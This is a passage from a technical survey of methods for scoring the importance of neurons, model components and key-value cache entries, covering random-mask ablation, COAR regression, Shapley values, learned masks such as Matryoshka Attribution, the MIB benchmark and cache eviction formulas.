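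Kramár and colleagues used p = 0.01 or 0.03 after noticing early on that larger values consistently did worse. But they judged the method by how well it found the largest single effects, which favours a small p. They describe the error from interactions as small, which is true when a component interacts with only a few others, but the error is p times the sum of its interactions with every other component. If a neuron's average interaction with each of the other 458,751 neurons in Llama were only 0.0001, the sum would be about 46, and p = 0.01 would leave an error of 0.46. Interactions of opposite sign would cancel some of this.

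A small p also makes larger backup groups very hard to detect. Suppose six neurons back each other up completely, so the target falls by 1 only when all six are off. Each neuron scores p⁵, which is about 0.00000002 at p = 0.03, and a mask switches off all six only about once in 1.4 billion passes. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found to promote words beginning with a vowel behave somewhat like this, so random masks at this rate would be unlikely to reveal them.

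Subsampling has an advantage when the researcher wants an average over many prompts. Each pass can use a new prompt as well as a new mask, so the number of passes does not have to grow with the number of prompts. A gradient method has to run on every prompt separately. Kramár and colleagues suggest subsampling for sets of prompts when the components, such as whole layers at each position of a long text, are too coarse for a reliable gradient but too numerous to test one by one.

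### Fitting a linear model to the masks

A difference of means ignores which other components each mask ablated. If an important component happens to be ablated more often when i is, the estimate attributes part of that component's effect to i until further passes even out the imbalance. Linear regression accounts for the other components by estimating all the scores together. The best-tested method of this kind is COAR (component attribution via regression). *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced it for image classifiers and also tried it on two language models.

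For each input, COAR ablates many random subsets, all containing the same fraction α of the components, and records the target each time. It then chooses a constant b and a score w_i for every component to minimise the squared error of

predicted target = b + (sum of w_i over the components that are still on).

The target is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. A positive w_i means that ablating component i is expected to lower the target. Because every subset has the same size, adding the same constant to every score and adjusting b to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine only the differences between scores, which are enough to rank the components.

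With independent masks and many passes, the regression score converges to the same value as the difference of means, so the backup neurons would again score p. Regression reduces the noise, but the score still depends on how many components are off.

Shah and colleagues tested the scores by ablating new random subsets and calculating the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual targets. The table gives the results for subsets of the same size as those used to fit the scores.

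| Model | Components | Ablated at once (%) | Ablations per input | Ablations per component | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 2,306 filters | 10 | 50,000 | 21.7 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 22,720 filters | 5 | 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 (text) | 64,512 weight-matrix rows | 2.5 | 200,000 | 3.1 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (text) | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5 | 100,000 | 1.8 | 0.66 |

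A filter, which researchers often call a neuron, is a small pattern detector that an image network slides across the picture. For GPT-2, Shah and colleagues averaged the target over all tokens of a short children's story and fitted separate scores for each of 1,000 stories. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, they fitted scores for 500 yes-or-no questions, each about a passage.

The GPT-2 components are rows of weight matrices, but many seem to correspond to neurons. The standard implementation of GPT-2 stores its matrices with one row per input, which gives 768 + 768 + 768 + 3,072 rows in each of 12 layers, or exactly 64,512. The 3,072 rows are the output vectors of the layer's neurons, and zeroing one is the same as zero-ablating that neuron at every position. If Shah and colleagues counted this way, 57 percent of the components were single neurons. The correlations cover neurons and attention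 rows together, so we can't tell from them how accurate the neuron scores are on their own.

A correlation of 0.85 means that the scores account for about 72 percent of the variation between random subsets. That is a lot for a method that assumes effects add up, and it suggests that interactions matter less in GPT-2 than one might expect from the backup example, at least when 2.5 percent of the rows are off. For Phi-2 and ResNet-50, the scores account for a little over 40 percent. The unexplained variation could come from interactions or from noise in the scores, and it isn't possible to tell from the correlations alone how much comes from each.

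COAR takes more forward passes than ablating each component on its own. On GPT-2 it took 200,000 passes per story, or 200 million for all 1,000 stories, while ablating each row separately would take 64,512 per story. The argument for COAR is that its scores predict joint ablations better than exact single effects do. On ResNet-50, with 5 percent of the filters off, the scores from exact single ablations reached a correlation of only 0.34, and they were the best of the four alternatives that Shah and colleagues tried. The others were a gradient estimate of the single effect and two methods based on integrated gradients, which correlated poorly with the measured targets in all three image models.

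COAR also beat single ablations on ResNet-50 when the two used similar amounts of compute. It used 20,000 passes, a fifth of its usual budget, and single ablations used 22,720. With fewer passes than scores, least squares has no unique solution, so the result depends partly on which solution the solver returns. On ResNet-18, the same fivefold reduction lowered the correlation only from about 0.7 to 0.65.

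These tests give COAR an advantage because they use the same kind of random joint ablation it was fitted to. The exact single effect is the better measure of the effect of removing one neuron from an intact model, because it is correct by definition. The language-model experiments did not include gradient scores, so the evidence that COAR outperforms them comes only from image models.

The choice of α affected the results, as the formula for D(i) predicts. When Shah and colleagues fitted scores to ResNet-50, those fitted with 5 percent of the filters off predicted small ablations better, and those fitted with 10 percent off predicted large ones better. On ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when they fitted the scores at 10 percent and tested them at 15.

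A good correlation over random subsets doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring components are the right ones to edit, so Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose ablations. To make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", they compared each filter's scores on ten pictures of fences with its scores on 50 random pictures, and ablated the filters with the largest standardised difference. Removing eight of the 22,720 filters reduced accuracy on fences from 66 to 20 percent without lowering overall accuracy. Eight filters chosen at random would be very unlikely to do this, so at least the top of the ranking is informative. They also trained a ResNet-18 on pictures in which a small blue square often marked aeroplanes. Ablating 25 filters raised accuracy on test pictures containing the square from 37 to 84 percent.

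### Shapley values from random orders

The dependence on p disappears if the researcher averages over every possible amount of damage. The Shapley value does this, because it averages a component's contribution over all orders of removal. By the time component i goes, anything from none to all of the other components may already be off, with every number equally likely. The value is therefore the average of D(i) over all p between 0 and 1:

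Shapley(i) = ∫₀¹ D(i) dp.

For a backup neuron, D(i) = p, so the integral is ½. If the target were ab, where both neurons are necessary, D(i) would be 1 − p and the integral would also be ½. The Shapley value thus removes the arbitrary choice of p, but it gives two neurons the same scores whether they back each other up or are both necessary. The scores therefore don't show whether ablating one of them is enough.

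Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea to the filters of image networks in *Neuron Shapley*. They favour the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide up a network's performance that satisfies these conditions: a component that never changes the performance gets zero, two interchangeable components get equal scores, and a component's score for the sum of two targets is the sum of its scores for each. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images.

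Exact calculation would require evaluating the network with every subset of the filters, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders. One order of n components takes n evaluations and provides one sample of each component's contribution. One way they reduced the number of evaluations was to stop partway through an order once performance fell below a threshold, and record zero for all remaining components. This reduced the number by close to a factor of ten.

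The other saving comes from a bandit algorithm, which uses the results so far to decide what to sample next. Ghorbani and Zou wanted the 100 filters with the largest values and did not need accurate values for the rest. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every filter and compares it with the hundredth-largest estimate. If that estimate is 0.02, a filter with an interval from 0.03 to 0.05 almost certainly belongs in the top 100, and one with an interval from 0 to 0.01 almost certainly does not, so neither needs more samples. A filter with an interval from 0.01 to 0.03 could be on either side of the boundary, so the algorithm keeps sampling it. The algorithm stops when no interval extends past the boundary on both sides by more than a small tolerance.

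On SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, the plain method took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, or roughly 300 million evaluations before any saving from early stopping. With the bandit rule, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples. The two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988, so the bandit rule lost little accuracy.

The largest test used Inception-v3, a photograph classifier with 17,216 filters. Ablating the ten filters with the highest values reduced its accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and ablating the top 20 reduced it to 8 percent. Ablating 20 random filters made no difference. This confirms that the method finds filters that matter together, but it does not show that ablating the 20 filters with the largest individual effects would have reduced accuracy less.

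*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses the same rule to choose which parts of a network to freeze. Training a network on a new task tends to destroy what it learned from earlier ones. After each task, the method estimates the Shapley values of the filters in a ResNet-18, freezes the filters with the highest values and trains the others on the next task. On ImageNet divided into ten tasks, the network reached 41.3 percent accuracy when it had to distinguish the classes of all the tasks. DyTox, which stores 20,000 old images for rehearsal, reached 40.15 percent. This is only indirect evidence for the scores, because the accuracy depends on the whole training procedure.

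Their version also uses simpler confidence intervals, based on the normal distribution. Ghorbani and Zou used a bound with an extra term that keeps the interval wide when there are few samples. Without that term, a filter whose first few samples happen to agree can get a very narrow interval, and sampling can stop too early for that filter.

Applying this to the neurons of a language model would take much more compute. One random order of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B takes up to 458,752 forward passes, as many as measuring each neuron's individual effect exactly, and yields only one noisy sample per neuron. The bandit rule helps by excluding the many neurons whose contributions are clearly close to zero, but it needs several samples of each first.

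Early stopping saves passes, but it also reveals a weakness in the Shapley value, which gives backup neurons less credit the more fragile the model is. Suppose a model stops working once a tenth of its components are off. Contributions beyond that point are zero, except for the effect of the collapse itself, which all components share equally. A neuron with an independent effect of 1 then gets 0.1, the integral of 1 from p = 0 to p = 0.1. Each of two backup neurons gets the integral of p over the same range, which is 0.005. That is a twentieth of the independent neuron's score, when it should be half according to the simple example.

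### Scoring the interactions themselves

The remaining approach gives interactions scores of their own. Let m_i be 1 if a mask ablates component i and 0 if it keeps it. Any effect can be written exactly as

E(m) = Σ β_i m_i + Σ β_ij m_i m_j + Σ β_ijk m_i m_j m_k + …

where the second sum covers all pairs, the third all triples, and so on. For the backup neurons, the coefficients are β_a = 0, β_b = 0 and β_ab = 1. If both neurons are necessary, they are 1, 1 and −1. The coefficients distinguish the two cases, which the Shapley value could not do, and they do not depend on p.

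There are too many interactions to measure each one separately. The 64,512 rows of GPT-2 form about 2.1 billion pairs, and n components have 2^n coefficients. We can estimate these only if almost all of them are close to zero. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) rely on this sparsity in *SPEX*, which uses specially designed masks and a decoding algorithm from communications engineering to recover the few large interactions. It handles around a thousand components and needs tens of thousands of forward passes. They developed it mainly for input features, such as the words of a prompt.

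*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of passes about tenfold. It fits a series of small decision trees to the masked model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because when several features have a large interaction, smaller groups of the same features usually have noticeable effects too, so the trees can find the interaction step by step. Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in a question-answering task and found interactions within and between layers.

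Whether the step-by-step search works depends on the masking rate. If masks switch off half of the components, each backup neuron has a difference of means of 0.5, and a tree can easily split on one neuron and then the other. At p = 0.01, the difference is only 0.01, and the first split would be hard to distinguish from noise. A model can often still process a prompt with half its words hidden, but it probably can't function with half its neurons switched off.

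The other obstacle is size. These methods can handle the 1,024 attention heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but not its 458,752 neurons. A researcher could keep only the thousand neurons with the highest gradient scores and look for interactions among those. But filtering by the plain gradient could discard the backup neurons that the search is meant to find, so integrated gradients would be safer.

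### Bounding what a gradient missed

Sampling can also check a gradient ranking instead of replacing it. Kramár and colleagues use random masks to limit how important a neuron far down the list could be:

1. Score all components with a gradient and set aside the top K, for instance 1,024.
2. Ablate random subsets of the remaining components, and compute D(i) and its standard error for each of them.
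3. Choose a threshold θ. For each component, test the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ in size.
4. Find the smallest θ at which the test rejects this hypothesis for every component at the chosen confidence level.

The result is a statement such as "with 99 percent confidence, no remaining component has an effect larger than θ". The null hypothesis is that a large effect is present, rather than the usual assumption of no effect, because the researcher wants to rule out large effects.

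Suppose one component has a difference of means of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.02. With many passes, the 99 percent limit is 2.33 standard errors above the estimate, or about 0.057. The component with the highest limit determines θ. This procedure needs no correction for multiple tests, even though it tests hundreds of thousands of components. If some component has an effect of θ or more, the procedure is wrong only if that component's own test is wrong, which has at most a 1 percent chance of happening.

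The large number of components also raises θ. Even if every true effect were zero, the largest of 458,752 differences would be nearly five standard errors by chance. Adding the 2.33 puts θ at about seven standard errors. A useful bound therefore requires enough passes to make the standard error several times smaller than the smallest effect of interest.

Kramár and colleagues compared the bounds with the true effects on Pythia-12B. In one case, the gradient had missed a component with a fairly large effect, and the bound settled near the true value after a moderate number of passes. In another case, which averaged over a set of prompts, the gradient had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling as they added passes. The check in this second case took substantially less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair of prompts.

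The guarantee relies on a test that assumes the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true on inspection, but they recommend a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the measurements, when the extra computation is feasible. The procedure also treats D(i) as the single effect, which is correct only if interactions are weak. It bounds only single effects, so it would miss a pair of backup neurons among the remaining components.

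### Whether a heavily ablated model is still the same model

The most serious objection to random masks is that they put the model in states it never reaches in normal use. Each GPT-2 mask in the COAR experiments switched off about 1,600 weight rows at once. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training, so the measured effects may reflect how the model breaks more than how it normally works. Shah and colleagues accept part of this objection. They point out that ablating a component shifts the activations in a systematic way rather than removing the component from the computation, and they define their scores as predictions of that shift's effect.

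Their main reply is to ablate few components at a time. To choose α, they measured how much accuracy the ablated model lost and how closely its outputs still followed the intact model's. Ablating 1 percent of the filters in ResNet-18 did little harm. At 15 percent, both ResNets lost substantial accuracy, while a vision transformer was much less affected. A fraction that is safe for one architecture may be too large for another, so the safe fraction would have to be measured again for each language model.

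Turning off a smaller fraction p of the components keeps the model closer to its normal state but provides less information about backups. That information comes entirely from masks that turn off two given components together, which are a fraction p² of all masks. This is one mask in four at p = 0.5, but only one in 1,600 at 2.5 percent and one in 10,000 at 1 percent. If p is small enough to keep the model in a normal state, the scores approach the effects of turning off each component alone, which a gradient estimates with a tiny fraction of the compute.

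The other reply is to use less disruptive ablations. Mean ablation, as in *Neuron Shapley*, at least keeps the average signal at its usual level. Copying values from a reference prompt gives each component a value it really takes, but randomly mixing values from two prompts still creates a combination that neither prompt would produce.

Shah and colleagues also halved the activations of the chosen filters in ResNet-18 instead of setting them to zero. The outputs stayed close to those of the intact network even with 30 percent of the filters halved. The scores had an average correlation above 0.75 with the measured targets for most fractions of filters between 1 and 40 percent. They were also similar to the scores from zero ablation and predicted the results of zero ablation, so the two methods seem to identify much the same filters in this network.

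Gentler ablations might therefore be a better way to find backups, because they allow a much larger p. If a mask halves both backup neurons, the target a + b − ab falls from 1 to 0.75, while halving only one changes nothing. At p = 0.4, each backup neuron scores 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and a neuron with an independent, linear effect of 1 scores 0.5, a ratio of one to five. Zeroing 2.5 percent of the components gives a backup neuron 0.025 and the independent neuron 1, a ratio of one to forty. But the advantage depends on how the neurons back each other up. If the target stays at 1 as long as a + b is at least 1, halving both has no effect, and only a full ablation shows that the model needs one of them.

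## The case for learning the mask directly

Mask learning uses gradient descent to search directly for a small group of neurons that preserves a behaviour, or one whose removal stops it. The search evaluates components together, so it accounts for their interactions from the start. Gradient methods and random masks instead score the components first and choose a set afterwards.

The best evidence for this view is a comparison with exact single ablations. Arora and colleagues ranked the attention heads and MLP blocks of four models by ablating each component alone, which took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task, and by learning a ranking in 500 training steps. They then kept the top components of each ranking and ablated the rest. The models favoured the right answer more strongly with the components from the learned ranking in all 12 combinations of model and task. Single ablations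 measure each component's individual effect exactly, so the difference probably comes from how the components combine.

Learned masks ranked head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small high, but single ablations ranked it among the lowest. The head belongs to the published set for the task with John and Mary. Its low ranking could be due to backup heads compensating when it is ablated, although Arora and colleagues did not test this.

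### Soft masks and sparsity penalties

Gradient descent cannot adjust a choice between on and off, so mask learning gives each component a keep weight z between 0 and 1. During the forward pass, the component's value becomes

z · (value it computes in this run) + (1 − z) · (value on the reference prompt).

The target is now a smooth function of the keep weights, and one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to all of them. Keeping everything would preserve the behaviour perfectly, so the training loss also includes a sparsity penalty, such as λ times the sum of the keep weights.

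Of the two backup neurons, such a mask keeps only one. With keep weights z_a and z_b, the target is z_a + z_b − z_a z_b. The penalty pushes both weights down from 1. Once one is slightly lower than the other, the target depends more on the higher one, and training ends with one neuron fully on and the other fully off. That is the smallest set that preserves the behaviour, but the neuron left out now looks irrelevant. A researcher who wants to stop the behaviour has to train the opposite mask, which ablates as little as possible while lowering the target. This mask must ablate both neurons. Arora and colleagues trained masks in both directions on heads and MLP blocks, and each kind did better on the test that matched its training.

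The keep weights must also end up close to 0 or 1, because a half-kept component is neither in the set nor out of it. Differentiable binary masking (DBM) computes each keep weight as z = σ(s/τ), where s is a learned score, σ is the logistic function, and τ is a temperature that falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. A score of 5 gives a keep weight of 0.52 at the start and practically 1 at the end.

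Node Pruning, which Arora and colleagues adapted from an earlier method for edges, uses random noise instead. It draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 at each step and computes

v = σ( log(u/(1 − u))/β + s ), z = 1.2v − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.

This is the hard-concrete distribution. The stretching and cutting make exact zeros and ones common. With β = 1 and a score of 0, z is exactly 0 in 8 percent of draws and exactly 1 in another 8 percent. With a score of 3, it is exactly 1 in about 65 percent of draws and almost never 0. Training therefore includes real ablations, but the probabilities still change smoothly with the score. The researcher sets a target share of components to ablate, and the penalty's weight rises during training while the mask misses that target.

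A mask trained this way selects components for only one set size. Training pushes the scores of components in the set towards 1 and all others towards 0, so the scores do little to show which members to keep if the researcher later wants a set half as large. Comparing sizes requires a separate run for each. For the heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues trained up to nine masks per task at 3,000 steps each, which took about fifty times as much compute as their own method.

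### Matryoshka Attribution

Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, trains a single ranking for all sizes at once. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and n − 1, where n is the number of components, and draw a prompt with its reference prompt.
2. Find the number c for which the keep weights z_i = σ(s_i + c) add up to k.
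3. Run the model with each component interpolated towards its value in the reference run according to its keep weight.
4. Compute the loss, here the negative of the logit difference between the right answer and the reference answer, and update the scores by gradient descent.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their keep weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every keep weight without changing their order, so each budget's set contains the sets for all smaller budgets.

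The nesting assumption can fail. If c is worth 1 alone, while a and b are each worth 0 alone but 3 together, the best single component is c and the best pair is a and b, so no single ranking gives both. Assuming nesting seems to do little harm in practice, at least for heads and MLP blocks. When Arora and colleagues trained separate masks at different sizes, the larger set contained on average 97 percent of the smaller one for DBM and 90 percent for Node Pruning, although neither method requires this.

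The update rule links the method to gradients. Let d_i be the slope of the logit difference with respect to component i's keep weight. The score changes in proportion to

z_i (1 − z_i) · (d_i − d̄),

where d̄ is a weighted average of the slopes of all components. The first factor is largest at z_i = 0.5, so a step mostly adjusts components near the boundary between kept and ablated. The second factor raises a component's score only if it helps more than the average.

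At the first step all scores are equal, so every keep weight is t = k/n. Averaging over random budgets then amounts to averaging over t from 0 to 1, and the expected change in the score is proportional to

∫₀¹ t(1 − t) · (d_i(t) − d̄(t)) dt.

Without the factor t(1 − t), the integral of d_i would be the integrated gradient along a path on which all keep weights rise together. The factor makes the middle of the path count most. In expectation, and up to an error of order 1/n, one step of plain gradient descent therefore gives these modified integrated gradients minus their average. Subtracting the average does not change the ranking.

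Drawing the budget k on a logarithmic scale instead of uniformly makes small budgets more common and changes the weight from t(1 − t) to 1 − t. This favours components that can produce the output with little help. With the weights scaled to average 1, the score of each backup neuron rises from ½ to ⅔, while the score of each neuron in a pair where both are necessary falls from ½ to ⅓.

The equivalence ends after the first step, because the scores then change the masks. If one of two backup neurons scores slightly higher, it is on more often and makes the other less useful, so the gap grows. The best ranking under this objective puts one of the two near the top and the other behind every component that still adds something, whereas integrated gradients would leave them tied. The final scores also have no natural unit, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, so they rank the components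 but do not estimate the size of any effect.

### The benchmark and its score

Researchers compare such rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It covers four tasks: completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The components are either heads and MLP blocks or the edges between them. Every prompt has a fixed reference prompt that supplies the replacement values. This matters because *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small changes in how researchers ablate often produce very different scores for the same set of components.

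The benchmark keeps a set S, ablates everything else and measures the logit difference m. Its faithfulness is

f(S) = (m(S) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept)).

When f is 1, the set has the same logit difference as the full model. Mueller and colleagues compute f for the top 0.1 percent of a ranking, then for larger shares up to 100 percent, and plot the results as a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A method can score well on CPR by finding components that support the answer. To score well on CMD, it must reproduce the full model, including the components that work against the answer.

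Entrants in an open competition in 2025 combined gradients with learned masks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The table shows CPR on the private test set for edge rankings.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge singly | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
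| Learned mask started from integrated gradients | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of that mask and three gradient scores | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Training a mask improved on the gradient scores it started from in two of the three cases. The improvement almost disappeared on CMD, where the last three methods tied at 0.03 and 0.02 on the task with names. On multiple choice, they scored 0.08, 0.07 and 0.04.

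Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka Attribution raised CPR much further, to an average of 5.6 for edges on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up at the time. The improvement over the runner-up ranged from 46 to 343 percent, depending on the model and task.

### Doubts about the score

A ranking that reproduced the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the kept components favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. The score is this high because components that oppose the right answer are at the bottom of the ranking, where the test ablates them. Such a ranking is useful for strengthening a behaviour, but it is a poor description of how the model normally produces that behaviour.

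Arora and colleagues themselves raise two objections to the score. Logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can make up for failure at others. The area also depends mostly on large sets. The sizes run from 0.1 to 100 percent, but the interval from 50 to 100 percent makes up half of the width over which the area is computed, and all sizes below 1 percent together make up about a hundredth. A ranking with a faithfulness of 0 at every measured size up to 20 percent, 10 at 50 percent and 1 at 100 percent would have a CPR of 4.25, even though its small sets are useless.

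They therefore added a measure called compactness, which cannot exceed 1. It is the share of prompts on which the kept set still gives the right answer a higher logit than the reference answer, averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as going from 10 to 100 percent. Compactness reverses the result for edges, with Matryoshka Attribution averaging 0.83 on the validation tasks and integrated gradients averaging 0.93.

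Changing the training loss also shows how much of the high CPR comes from the objective. On ten tasks with heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues replaced the logit difference with the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, a loss that rewards reproducing the model. Average CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.98, while compactness stayed at 0.52. The method can find sets that match the model about as well as it can find sets that exaggerate the model's preference, but the exaggerating sets score higher on CPR.

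### Results on neurons

The original benchmark has no rankings of MLP neurons, so Arora and colleagues added them for Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate score for each neuron at each token position. Four of the eight tasks test subject–verb agreement, and the other four involve addition, months, weekdays and hours. The table gives averages over all eight.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution, uniform budgets | 6.2 | 0.56 |
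| Matryoshka Attribution, logarithmic budgets | 3.9 | 0.62 |
| DBM, one mask per task | 4.8 | 0.25 |
| Node Pruning, one mask per task | 2.8 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Plain gradient (attribution patching) | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |

For small sets of neurons, integrated gradients do about as well as the best learned ranking and much better than masks trained for a single size. Learning has a clear advantage only on CPR. That advantage comes from the learning itself, since Matryoshka Attribution with the learning switched off reached a CPR of 1.5, the same as integrated gradients. The case for learning masks on neurons is therefore strong for finding the components that push hardest towards an answer, but weak for finding the smallest set that still gives it.

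Each ranking of neurons took 5,000 training steps with one backward pass each. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, this comes to roughly 20,000 forward passes, including the reference run, which is a tenth of what COAR used for one short story in GPT-2. The gradient methods in the table used similar amounts of compute. But the 5,000 steps produce one ranking for a whole task. A researcher interested in a single prompt would have to train again, whereas a plain gradient needs only one backward pass.

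Learned rankings also depend on training settings that gradient scores don't have. Adam, the optimiser used here, divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant ε. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, gradients of 0.001 and 0.00001 both move a score by almost the full learning rate on the first step, so the score of a neuron that hardly matters changes as much as that of a neuron that matters a hundred times more. With ε = 0.01, the larger gradient moves the score about 90 times as far as the smaller one. Arora and colleagues checked the rankings against the layer-18 neurons for arithmetic that Shilov and colleagues also used. The method found these neurons at least as well as integrated gradients did with the larger ε, but with the usual value it did no better than chance, and neither did DBM or Node Pruning. A researcher without a list of known neurons might not notice the failure,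 because CPR can stay high.

Learning the mask directly lets the researcher train with the same ablation they will use later, an advantage that does not depend on the score. Gradient methods that did well when ablated components took values from a reference prompt did much worse when Arora and colleagues set those components to zero. Matryoshka Attribution, retrained with zero ablation, did well in both cases.

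### Masks chosen to cause damage

A learned mask is tested on very few of the possible ablations. A ranking of n components defines only n + 1 of the 2^n possible sets, and each test ablates everything outside the set together. Suppose the target is c + a − b, where a, b and c are neuron activations, all equal to 1. Keeping only c gives 1, the same as the full model, because the effects of a and b cancel. A mask trained to reproduce the model could therefore discard both neurons, even though ablating a alone lowers the target to 0 and ablating b alone raises it to 2.

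In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition. Every set that includes the important parts must reproduce the model's output, whichever other parts it includes. In the example, a and b would both count as important. Their parts are pieces of weight matrices rather than neurons, and each piece is the product of a column vector and a row vector. They split a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 pieces in active use, of which 205 on average are important at a given token position.

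Testing every combination is impossible, so training uses two kinds of mask. Both leave the important pieces on and turn the others down by varying amounts. Random masks choose the amounts at random, while adversarial masks use gradient ascent to find the amounts that change the output most. Their effects can differ greatly when many pieces cancel. For example, there might be 100 pairs of pieces that cancel, where turning off one member of a pair shifts the target by 1. If a random mask scales each piece by its own number between 0 and 1, most of the shifts offset one another and the total is typically about 4. An adversarial mask can turn off the member of each pair that pushes the target in one particular direction, which shifts the target by 100.

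In the trained decomposition, random masks raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. Adversarial masks produced a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Prediction loss and KL divergence are different measures, but a divergence of 40 means the output bears almost no relation to the original. Masking certain combinations of pieces that looked unimportant under random masks can therefore still destroy the output, even though the decomposition was trained against such attacks.

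Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every attack, and they leave open how much robustness is enough. With thousands of adjustable pieces, a long search may find combinations unrelated to how the model works on real text. Adversarial masks also don't solve the problem of backup neurons. If a mask keeps neuron a and discards its backup b, no way of ablating b changes the output, so the attack doesn't reveal that b was left out.

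## Scoring entries of the key-value cache

Most research on which cache entries matter comes from engineers trying to save memory rather than explain a model. Llama-3.1-8B stores 65,536 numbers for every token, so at two bytes per number, a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes about 1.1 gigabytes. Eviction methods shrink the cache by scoring its entries and deleting those with the lowest scores. The scoring must take much less time than the model needs to answer, so these methods can't test entries one by one. But deleting an entry has a simple effect on its attention head, and a researcher can calculate that effect without rerunning the model.

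### What a deletion changes

Write a head's output as o = Σ a_i v_i, with attention weights a_i and value vectors v_i. Deleting entry j removes the term a_j v_j. The softmax then divides the remaining weights by 1 − a_j, so that they again sum to one. The new output is (o − a_j v_j)/(1 − a_j), and the change is

Δo = a_j (o − v_j) / (1 − a_j).

*CAOTE* (Goel, Park et al., 2025) proves this formula and uses the length of Δo as an eviction score. An entry scores high if it receives a lot of attention and its value is far from the head's output. Deleting an entry whose value equals the head's output leaves that output unchanged, however much attention the entry receives.

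Suppose an attention head has three cache entries, with attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 1, 0 and 6. The head's output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.2.

| Entry | Attention weight | Value | Output after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1.71 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | 0.67 | −0.53 |

Ranking the entries by the size of the change reverses their order by attention weight.

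A common shortcut is to multiply each entry's attention weight by the length of its value vector, which gives scores of 0.6, 0 and 0.6 here. These scores measure how much the output changes when an entry's value is set to zero and the attention weights stay the same. They miss the effect of deleting B, which frees 30 percent of the attention for the other two entries. The error is largest for attention sinks, usually the first few tokens of a text, which receive a large share of the attention in many heads although their values are small. If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero, its score is zero, yet deleting it makes the head's output ten times larger. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) scales its scores by value length and therefore has to exempt sinks from eviction.

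Deleting several entries together adds their numerators but changes the denominator to 1 − A, where A is their total attention weight. The effects are therefore not additive, even within one head. Suppose two entries each have value 1 and weight 0.45, for example because the text states the same fact twice, and a third has value 0 and weight 0.1. The output is 0.9. Deleting one copy lowers it by only about 0.08, because most of the freed attention goes to the other copy. Deleting both lowers it by 0.9. Repeated information therefore creates backups like those described for neurons, here as a direct result of the softmax.

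The formula is exact for one head and one query, as long as the queries, keys and values in that layer stay fixed. It does not account for how later layers respond or for the queries of tokens the model has yet to generate.

### From attention weights to logits

The oldest eviction scores use attention weights alone. H2O (2023) adds up the attention an entry has received from all later tokens, as *DepthKV* (2026) describes. This favours early entries because more tokens come after them. TOVA uses only attention from the latest token, and SnapKV uses attention from the last part of the prompt.

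All three assume that future tokens will attend to the same entries as past tokens did. *Expected Attention* (2025) instead estimates what future queries will look like and how much attention each entry will receive from them. KVzip scores an entry by how much it helps the model reconstruct the original text from the cache, so that the smaller cache can be used for different questions. Kim and Park's method, PRKV, follows attention over several steps. If many tokens attend to token B and B attends to token A, those tokens also add to A's score. PRKV calculates these scores with PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. In a test on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the entries it selected received more of the later attention than those selected by direct attention.

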